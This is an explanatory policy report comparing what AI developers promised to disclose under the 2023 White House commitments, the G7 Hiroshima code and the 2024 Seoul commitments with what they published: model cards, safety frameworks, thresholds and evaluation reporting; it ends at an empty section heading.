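# What AI companies promised to disclose under the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments, and what they published

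## What are the three commitments, and what makes a disclosure useful?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models know more than anyone else about what those models can do, so governments, researchers and customers depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments produced three sets of promises for AI developers that covered publication, among other things: the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. All three are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for breaking them.

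### The three texts

The White House commitments are the oldest. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden convened seven companies to announce eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI systems. The announcement, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House described the promises at the time as "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth company on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). According to the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies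 intend the promises to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force.

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) followed with the Hiroshima code in October 2023, under Japan's chairmanship. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven actions, which the governments offer as "voluntary guidance". Companies, universities, civil-society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. Unlike the other two texts, it has no list of companies or signing procedure, so there is no signatory count to compare with the White House's sixteen. The G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a questionnaire for that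 purpose in February 2025.

The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit they co-hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies. Nine had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and xAI from the United States. On 7 February 2025, an update to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which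 brought the total to twenty. Nvidia had also made the White House commitments, so ten companies are party to both.

Each company's central promise at Seoul was to publish a new type of document, a safety framework on severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The archive also holds the text of the commitments, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

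### Model reports and safety frameworks

Apart from the questionnaire answers, most of what companies have published on these subjects takes one of two forms.

A model report is about one product. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines it as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. Companies call theirs model cards or system cards. A typical sentence in one gives a single model's result on a test that has already been run. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers a model released in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On a virology exam with questions that include images, Anthropic reported, "Mythos 5.1 achieved a score of 0.58".

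A safety framework sets out how a company intends to look for severe risks in any model it builds, and what it will do if it finds them. The names vary here too. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes an example from Amazon. If testing shows that a model has crossed one of Amazon's danger levels, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises like this.

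Readers can usually tell a commitment from a reported result by the grammar. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks over time, counts a sentence as a commitment if the company is its subject and the verb is "will", "must", "intend" or similar, or if the sentence states a standing practice in the present tense. It does not count sentences that report the result of a past evaluation. Its coding rule is broad, since "may" and "could" also qualify as commitment verbs.

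OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity, and described the encryption, access controls and monitoring that OpenAI had applied to it internally. Readers need the framework to check what "Critical" obliges OpenAI to do, and the system card to learn that a model has reached that level.

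Some documents fall between the two. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports on a separate schedule from its system cards. These reports cover all its models as of a given date and discuss its protections in depth.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Others measure people, as in human uplift studies, where researchers compare how well people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

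Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. The White House text also uses the phrase "adversarial testing", and treats red-teaming as one sort of evaluation. Its results are often expert judgements, which are harder to summarise than an exam mark. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Even on the same scale, ratings evidently depend a good deal on who does the testing.

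A threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A test score is only evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. On the virology exam, human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that average, but Anthropic concluded from its automated tests only that the model "may cross" the threshold, and applied the corresponding protections as a precaution.

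A note in the Seoul text says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. If only the company can, the note is of little use to anyone else.

### Comparable and checkable

Publication is useful because outsiders can act on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It argues that thorough documentation gives governments and third parties the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. A disclosure needs two qualities to provide that evidence.

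Two companies' disclosures are comparable if they address the same question about the same kind of object in the same terms. A disclosure is checkable if it is specific enough that evidence obtainable outside the company could show it to be false, even if no one has checked it.

Take three statements that a company might make about the same biological-risk test. All of them, and the names in them, are invented.

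1. "We test our models extensively for biological risk."
2. "Our model scored 61% on the Pathogen Handling Test."
3. "Version 4.2 of our model scored 61% on the 200 multiple-choice questions of the Pathogen Handling Test. This is the average of ten runs, with web search available and safety refusals disabled. Practising virologists averaged 40%. The Larkfield Institute repeated the test on the same version and got 60%."

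The first statement is nearly useless because "extensively" could describe one quick test or four hundred. No realistic evidence could show it false, and if two companies both make it, readers can't compare their testing.

The second at least commits the company to a figure. But if a rival reports 45% on the same test, the two scores may not be comparable, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly even if it could answer them. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biological results from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to reporting only results with safeguards on as a known problem, because it can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them.

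The developer may also have changed the test but kept its name. In its report on an earlier model, o3, OpenAI used a published benchmark on laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow it unless the developer documents it well.

Much smaller changes can matter. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the virology exam. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic regards these differences as too small to mean anything, which seems fair. But even with correct figures from the same company for the same exam, someone who compared Mythos 5.1's new score of 0.58 with Opus 5's old 0.59 would rank the two models in the wrong order.

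The third statement closes most of these gaps. It gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number and type of questions, the number of runs and the human baseline. These make up a good part of the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. An outside reviewer could also contradict the company's account. This check matters most when the details are too dangerous to publish. For those cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the model report.

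McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not whether the test itself is good. Anthropic, for example, intends to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. A company could report that test in full detail and still mislead its readers.

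A statement can also be comparable without being checkable. Suppose two companies run the same confidential set of questions under the same conditions, each on an unreleased version of its model with the safeguards removed. Their scores can be compared, but outsiders cannot show either score to be wrong because they have no access to the questions or the model versions. McCaslin and colleagues concede that, for reasons like these, even a highly detailed report may not allow others to repeat every result.

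Suppose a company writes its own test, publishes every question and runs it on a model that anyone can use. A sceptic could repeat the test and catch a false score. But if no other company uses the test, readers have no other company's score to compare it with. The score may not even be comparable with the company's own earlier figures. OpenAI warned readers of the Astra card that scores from previous system cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

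Safety frameworks are also hard to check because nobody can show that a company has broken an if-then promise until the condition is met. Some of their promises are still easy to check. Anthropic states that it publishes a system card alongside each model release, which anyone can verify on release day. Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" is harder to check, since Amazon decides what is appropriate. Nothing xAI does could contradict what it says about its numerical benchmarks, because it introduces them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Its framework should otherwise be among the easiest to check, since it is one of two that METR singles out as relying heavily on such benchmarks.

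## What did each text require companies to disclose?

The White House commitments focus on model reports, the Seoul commitments focus on safety frameworks, and the Hiroshima code covers both. The later texts reuse much of the White House wording but change it in places.

### The White House commitments

The main promise about publication is the sixth of the eight. In it, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House text lists four things that each report should include:

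- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment

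In addition to the items on this list, the commitment's heading covers the model's capabilities and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

In the first item, "the safety evaluations conducted" could mean a list of tests or the scores from them. Only the fourth item mentions results. The preamble to the July 2023 text suggests it means scores, since it states that companies have a duty to test their systems and to make "the results of those assessments public". But the preamble isn't one of the eight commitments, and the September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has no such preamble.

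Commitment 1 is mostly about red-teaming, but at the end the companies also commit to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports. A report that meets both commitments therefore describes how the company tested the model as well as what it found.

The White House text mentions "safety procedures" but doesn't require a safety framework. A company can describe the precautions it took with one model without committing to anything if the next model is more dangerous. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments don't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. The commitments also don't specify whether senior staff must see the results first, or whether outside experts will test the final version or an earlier one. A company could publish alarming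 results and still release the model without breaking its promise to report.

Commitment 1 also names five subjects for red-teaming: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks. The companies promised to give these "significant attention" when testing, but did not promise to report on each one. In the September version, the list applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

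The two versions also differ on which models need a report. The July version covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own previous best. A company that improves on its own best model but remains behind a rival would need to publish a report under the September wording, but may not under the July wording, depending on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, practically every flagship model since then qualifies, but if it means the time of each release, only a new industry leader does.

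Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this loose wording difficult to apply when they scored companies on it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned commitment 6 into seven yes-or-no questions, one each for capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. They then had to supply their own criteria for a "yes", deciding, for instance, that a limitation counts only if it is specific to the model rather than true of AI in general. Across all eight commitments, two researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or about three-quarters. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven documentation from the companies.

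### The Hiroshima code

Action 3 of the Hiroshima code, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, closely follows the White House's commitment 6. Organisations should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all new significant releases of advanced AI systems. The reports should again cover four items: details of evaluations, capacities and limitations, effects on society, and the results of red-teaming.

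The G7's Hiroshima code adds to the White House commitment. It says evaluations should cover risks to human rights as well as to safety, security and society, and it extends the discussion of societal effects to privacy and personal data. It also includes the system's capacities in the list of items to disclose, while the White House commitment mentions them only in its heading.

The code also introduces the list with the words "for example", so a company can leave out its red-teaming results without contradicting the code, by arguing that the rest of its report is meaningful enough. The code asks organisations to follow all eleven actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so a company that considers its system fairly harmless can also justify a less detailed report.

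Under Action 3, reports should be "sufficiently clear and understandable" for deployers (organisations that use a model in a product or service) and users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The other texts have no real equivalent. The White House signatories only acknowledged that users should understand a system's known capabilities and limitations.

The Hiroshima code sensibly requires reports to be clear to users, but clarity alone doesn't make a report checkable. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patient notes needs a plain warning that the system sometimes gets drug doses wrong. A researcher who doubts the company's stated error rate needs the test questions, the model version and the scoring rule. A single report could serve both readers, but the code only requires it to be clear to the hospital. Action 3 says technical documentation should support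 the reports, but it doesn't clearly require companies to publish that documentation.

Action 5 covers company-wide policies. Organisations "are expected to establish and disclose their AI governance policies" and the mechanisms for carrying them out. The policies should include processes to evaluate and reduce risks and to hold people accountable. Where appropriate, organisations should also disclose privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

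Of the three texts, only the Hiroshima code has separate actions for model reports and governance policies. Under the White House commitments, companies describe their procedures inside model reports, and the Seoul commitments cover model reporting in part of one sentence. But Hiroshima's action 5, on governance policies, is much less specific than the Seoul requirements for a safety framework. It sets no thresholds and no point at which a company should stop. It also addresses "the range of risks associated with AI systems" rather than the most severe ones, so a company could satisfy it with a general governance policy that never mentions biological weapons.

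*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough measure of how much the two earlier texts cover by comparing each with 100 indicators from an index that scores AI developers on transparency. The White House commitments matched seven indicators and the Hiroshima code matched twelve.

All seven White House matches are among the twelve. They are central documentation of the model; descriptions of its capabilities, limitations and risks; evaluations of intentional and unintentional harm; and a statement of permitted and prohibited uses. The Hiroshima code adds a description of mitigations, a way for people to know that they are dealing with an AI system, a policy on protecting users' data, and two types of documentation for those who build on or use the model. Only one person judged each text, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that wording this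 general is hard to match to narrow indicators. I wouldn't be

 surprised if a second judge arrived at slightly different totals, but the pattern fits the wording: the code covers more subjects in about the same detail.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text in AGORA's archive describes what a safety framework must contain across eight numbered paragraphs, not in a separate list. Paragraph VIII refers to the framework "as described under I-VI", which suggests that the first six paragraphs serve as its outline.

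Under Paragraph I, companies should assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take into account how well their safeguards work.

Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments is the most demanding, and neither of the earlier texts contains anything similar. Each company must set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and must monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It should also explain how it decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk.

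The companies decide for themselves what is intolerable, although they should seek input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that there is no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk. A note in the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors. One company could set its threshold by what a model can do, and another by the number of deaths it expects after safeguards. Both would have followed paragraph II, but readers would struggle to tell which threshold was stricter.

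Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Paragraph IV requires them to set out what they will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. They may continue developing or deploying the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

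*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this last promise as "a strong pre-commitment", and it is stronger than anything in the other two texts. But each company sets its own threshold and judges the remaining risk itself, so a company that set its threshold high enough could agree to paragraph IV without ever expecting to act on it.

Paragraph V adds processes for monitoring whether safeguards remain adequate, and paragraph VI covers internal accountability, including how companies assign responsibilities and resources.

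Under paragraph VII, companies must be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding commitments, with exceptions for some sensitive information. Readers should therefore learn whether a company is carrying out its plan, as well as what the plan says. The paragraph doesn't specify any document for this. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the company's risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", "nobody outside the company takes part" would be a complete answer, and one that could at least be checked.

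The companies also promised to explain publicly any later changes in their approach and the reasons for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows that without those reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a justified adaptation from a weakened promise.

Stelling and colleagues judge frameworks by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They expect a company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and to pair measurable signs of danger with measurable requirements for safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds, but did not commit to this level of precision. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, thresholds are often defined by words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached.

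The Seoul text's second promise about publication is to publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. It is the sixth of eight "current best practices" that the companies commit to before the numbered paragraphs. These practices are the headings of the eight White House commitments, lightly edited and in the same order.

The Seoul sentence extended a reduced version of the White House promise to companies that had never made it. Ten of the Seoul signatories listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral AI, xAI and Zhipu, are not party to the White House commitments. The Seoul sentence does not require a report for each significant release, the four specified contents or a discussion of societal risks, so on a literal reading, xAI could satisfy it with a web page.

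The six White House signatories that didn't sign at Seoul, Apple among them, took on none of the duties about thresholds.

### The three texts side by side

The three texts use verbs of different strength. The White House signatories "commit to publish". The Seoul signatories "will" set out thresholds and "will provide transparency" when their approach changes. In the Hiroshima code, governments tell organisations what they "should" do, and the firmest wording about publication is "are expected to". The code uses "commit" in a few places, for example on safety research, but never for publication.

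All three texts are voluntary, so the choice of verb has no legal effect, but it does affect whether a critic can fairly accuse a company of breaking its word. That accusation is fair if the company signed "commit to publish" and published nothing. A company that ignored a "should" addressed to organisations in general has only disregarded advice.

Even the firmer texts, the White House and Seoul commitments, are more definite about producing a document than about its contents. The White House signatories commit to publish reports, but the reports "should include" the four items. The Seoul signatories will set thresholds, but the explanation and examples "should" accompany them.

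| Subject of disclosure | White House (commitment) | Hiroshima (action) | Seoul (paragraph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Report on each significant new model in scope (6) | Transparency report on each significant release (3); governance and risk policies (5) | Safety framework on severe risks |
| Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Yes (6) | Yes (3) | Yes, as a best practice |
| Safety evaluations | Yes (6) | Details, as an example (3) | How the company assesses risk (I) |
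| Results of red-teaming | Yes (6) | Yes, as an example (3) | Not specified |
| Societal risks | Yes (6) | Yes, with privacy and human rights added (3) | Not specified |
| Safeguards | Safety procedures, inside the model report (1) | Mitigation measures (5) | How the company chooses and applies them (III) |
| Thresholds, with reasons and examples | No | No | Yes (II) |
| Response when a model meets a threshold | No | No | Yes (IV) |
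| Internal accountability | No | Yes (5) | Yes (VI) |
| Role of outsiders | Not specified | Not specified | Yes (VIII) |
| Clarity for deployers and users | Acknowledged for users only (6) | Yes (3) | No |
| Reasons for later changes | No | No | Yes |

Because the texts overlap, one document can serve several of them. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, groups its system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks under a single entry on public reporting, which it links to both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Using the same documents for both saves the company work, but the page is organised by theme, so readers who want to know whether Anthropic has met a particular clause have to match the documents to that clause themselves.

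### What none of them asked for

None of the texts set a common format for disclosure. Action 10 of the Hiroshima code comes closest, encouraging organisations to contribute to international standards, including standards for public reporting. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* reports that the questionnaire for the code came later, after a G7 request in 2024.

The Seoul signatories had no template either, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the different schemes they came up with. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", while Microsoft sorts models into risk levels from low to critical. The two companies may not mean the same degree of danger by "critical".

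None of the three texts names a test that companies must run or a score that should cause concern. The White House and Hiroshima texts do name subjects for testing, such as cyber capabilities. The Seoul text leaves "severe risks" undefined, so each company chooses which dangers its framework covers.

The three texts also set no minimum for how much detail companies had to give about their methods. Bommasani and colleagues criticise government transparency requirements for failing to specify how precise figures should be or how developers should report evaluations. Their example comes from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Google compared Gemini's score directly with GPT-4's, although Gemini was given 32 worked examples and prompts to reason step by step, while GPT-4 was given five examples and no such prompts. A company could publish a comparison like that in a model report and still comply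 with all three texts.

This vagueness can reasonably be defended for the choice of tests, but less so for method. The White House text describes evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Alaga and colleagues note that flexibility lets developers fit a framework to their own circumstances. Fixing a list of tests in 2023 would have been risky, because the tests might soon have become obsolete. But a company can state how many questions it asked and which model version it tested before anyone agrees on the best test.

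Companies also had no duty to disclose what went into a model. Bommasani and colleagues found that neither the White House nor the Hiroshima text matched any of their indicators on training data, labour or computing power. Action 11 of the Hiroshima code comes closest, stating that suitable measures on data "could include transparency". The Seoul text doesn't mention training data.

The texts encourage testing by outsiders, but none requires a company to publish an outside tester's own findings or enough information for someone else to repeat a test.

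Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments do not define satisfactory conduct, and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts have the same weakness.

None of the texts required companies to say what they had left out. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer should keep the heading for any missing item, state that the information is unavailable and, where possible, explain why. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4, stating that it was withholding the model's size and training data for competitive and safety reasons. Without such a note, a reader who finds nothing about cyberattacks in a model report can't tell whether the company didn't test for them or withheld the results.

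## Who was to receive the information, and how often?

The public is the main audience for the information under all three texts. None requires a company to file its public report with anyone, and only the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing anything.

| | White House | Hiroshima | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | The public, with deployers and users in mind; public authorities "as appropriate" | The public; then "trusted actors", such as home governments, for details too sensitive to publish |
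| Trigger | A significant public release of a model above the industry frontier (July 2023) or the company's own best (September 2023) | A significant new release of an advanced AI system | For the framework, signing; for updates, a change of approach |
| Deadline | None | None | The Paris summit of February 2025, for the framework |
| Update rule | None | Keep reports up to date and update policies regularly | Publish changes of approach, with reasons |
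| Exemption | Safety evaluations that would be irresponsible to disclose | Intellectual property, under the action on information sharing | Details that would increase risk or do disproportionate commercial harm |

### Recipients

A White House signatory could keep its promise to report by putting a document on its own website. It didn't have to notify the government or send a copy to an agency. Wang and colleagues call this a design flaw, because nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. Without one, they had to review hundreds of documents to score sixteen companies, and they found that companies often take documents down from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. Requiring companies to file their reports with an agency would at least have preserved a dated copy of each one that the company couldn't edit.

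Commitment 2 of the White House text covers sharing information with governments and other companies, and is much looser than the commitment on public reports. Companies promised to join or set up a forum that "can facilitate" such sharing. By the end of 2024, all sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Wang and colleagues found evidence of only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Others may have shared more in private, since the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves.

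Under action 4 of the Hiroshima code, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, organisations should also share evaluation reports and information about risks with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. The code names no authority to receive them. When the OECD later opened its questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), companies had to decide whom they were addressing. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article based on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to respond, found five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the companies' own staff. It recommends that each organisation state whom its report is for.

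Under paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, companies are to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. If they can't publish more detailed information, they "should still share" it with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". The text defines a home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, but it doesn't define a trusted actor.

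Google's home government is the United States, as *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out. Mistral AI's is France, and Zhipu's is China. The United Kingdom co-hosted the summit and has its own institute for testing AI models, but it is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories. It receives confidential details only from companies that choose to treat it as a trusted actor. No government is therefore guaranteed to receive such details from all the companies, and the commitments include no provision for governments to share what they receive with each other.

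The public also may not learn whether this private sharing took place. Paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders, comes closest to requiring companies to disclose it. In April 2025 Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American institute had tested its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They described this as a potential breach of paragraph VIII. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, called it an explicit violation in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

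The more cautious reading fits the wording better. Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how outsiders take part in "the process of assessing the risks" of their models, and a company could do that once, in general terms, without naming each model's testers. By August 2025 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the same model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company replied that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK institute was among its testers.

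### Deadlines and updates

The White House and Hiroshima texts link reports to releases, but neither sets a deadline. A report published on release day and one published a year later would both satisfy the literal wording.

The contents of a White House report suggest that it should appear early. A company that did its adversarial testing properly has the results before release, so it only has to write them up. Users also need to know a model's limitations when they start using it. But this is an argument about what is reasonable, and a company can answer it by promising a report later. In April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that one was "forthcoming", and critics had no deadline to hold Google to.

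The White House text has no rule on updates, so a company that discovers a serious weakness a month after release can leave its original report unchanged. The Hiroshima code is better because it calls for organisations to keep their reports "up-to-date", though it sets no interval. The OECD's questionnaire includes a question on how often companies usually update such reports. In response, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's website and states that the company publishes a card or an addendum with each model release, but gives no frequency. The OECD (2026) invites organisations to update their questionnaire answers every year.

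The Seoul signatories had almost nine months, until the Paris summit of February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* added the exception "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, for example, had published its first framework in September 2023. The deadline made little sense for the four companies that joined the official list only days before the summit, and the text sets no other date for latecomers.

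After the summit, a company that changes its approach has to explain the change publicly, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand and has no deadline for the explanation. A company that leaves its framework unchanged has nothing to update, even if its models have become far more capable. It still has to be transparent with the public about how it is implementing the framework, but the text sets no schedule for that.

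A fixed reporting period would have been easier to enforce through public pressure. If a company promises a report every six months and seven months pass without one, anyone can see that it is late. When reports are due only for certain releases, critics must first show that a release required one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a set of commitments, explaining what they did about each one. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

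### Which releases required a report?

In a hypothetical example, a company called Norvale releases Norvale 4, which is better than its previous best model, Norvale 3, but weaker than a rival's best model.

The September 2023 wording of the White House commitments requires a report on Norvale 4, but the July 2023 wording doesn't if "the current industry frontier" moves with each release. Yet a model slightly behind the leading one may be almost as dangerous.

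With the frontier fixed at its July 2023 level instead, Norvale 4 needs a report if it is more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other models on the market that summer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took this reading in its note *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The September text doesn't indicate whether it replaced the July wording for the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by judging every company on its flagship model, though they acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

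The Hiroshima code requires a report on Norvale 4 if it is a significant release of an advanced system, regardless of how it compares with a rival's models or the company's earlier ones. It would be hard to argue that the release is not significant, because Norvale 4 is the company's new flagship.

The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which AGORA's copy defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Norvale 4 doesn't meet that definition if it is read literally. If Norvale had signed, it would still have to publish a safety framework, because that promise applies to the company rather than to a particular release.

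Suppose Norvale also releases Norvale 4 Mini, which is smaller, cheaper and weaker than Norvale 4. Neither White House wording requires a report on Mini, and the model also falls outside the Seoul definition. Whether the Hiroshima commitments require a report depends on what "significant" means. Mini probably doesn't count if the word refers to capability, but it could if the word refers to effects on society, since a cheap model with fifty million users could affect society more than the flagship.

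Companies can argue about such cases. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. The White House commitments compare models by how powerful they are "overall", but include no method for weighing better programming against weaker performance elsewhere.

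Norvale's third model, Norvale 5, is its most powerful, and only the company's staff use it. The White House commitment covers "public releases", so it requires no report on Norvale 5. Action 3 of the Hiroshima code covers "releases", which also seems to exclude the model, although the company's published risk policies should extend to models in development. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts both cover the risks of a model that never leaves the company, but neither requires a public report on Norvale 5 specifically. Action 1 of the Hiroshima code asks organisations to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development. If Norvale 5 meets the definition of frontier AI, the Seoul commitments are firmer, because Norvale would have to stop developing the model if the company couldn't keep severe risks below its threshold.

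Keeping Norvale 5 private could even remove the duty to report on Norvale 4. The September wording of the White House text covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company", which could be a model the company hasn't released. If Norvale 5 already exists when Norvale 4 comes out, Norvale 4 isn't the company's most powerful model, so on a literal reading no report is due. The drafters can hardly have intended this, but companies often have a stronger model in-house than the one they are selling.

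Companies also release models in stages. Anthropic typically gives access to employees first, then to selected customers, and then more widely. It gave one model, Mythos Preview, to a group of launch partners for defensive security work, and later to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This is probably a "release" under the Hiroshima commitments, but it is harder to call it a "public release" under the White House commitments.

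Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge from 25 March 2025, according to PauseAI's timeline, but Google's head of product for Gemini said it had no model card because the release was "experimental". The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts make no exception for experimental releases, and a model that anyone can use is public in the ordinary sense of the word. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, and said that a more detailed report would follow with the final version.

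### What companies could withhold

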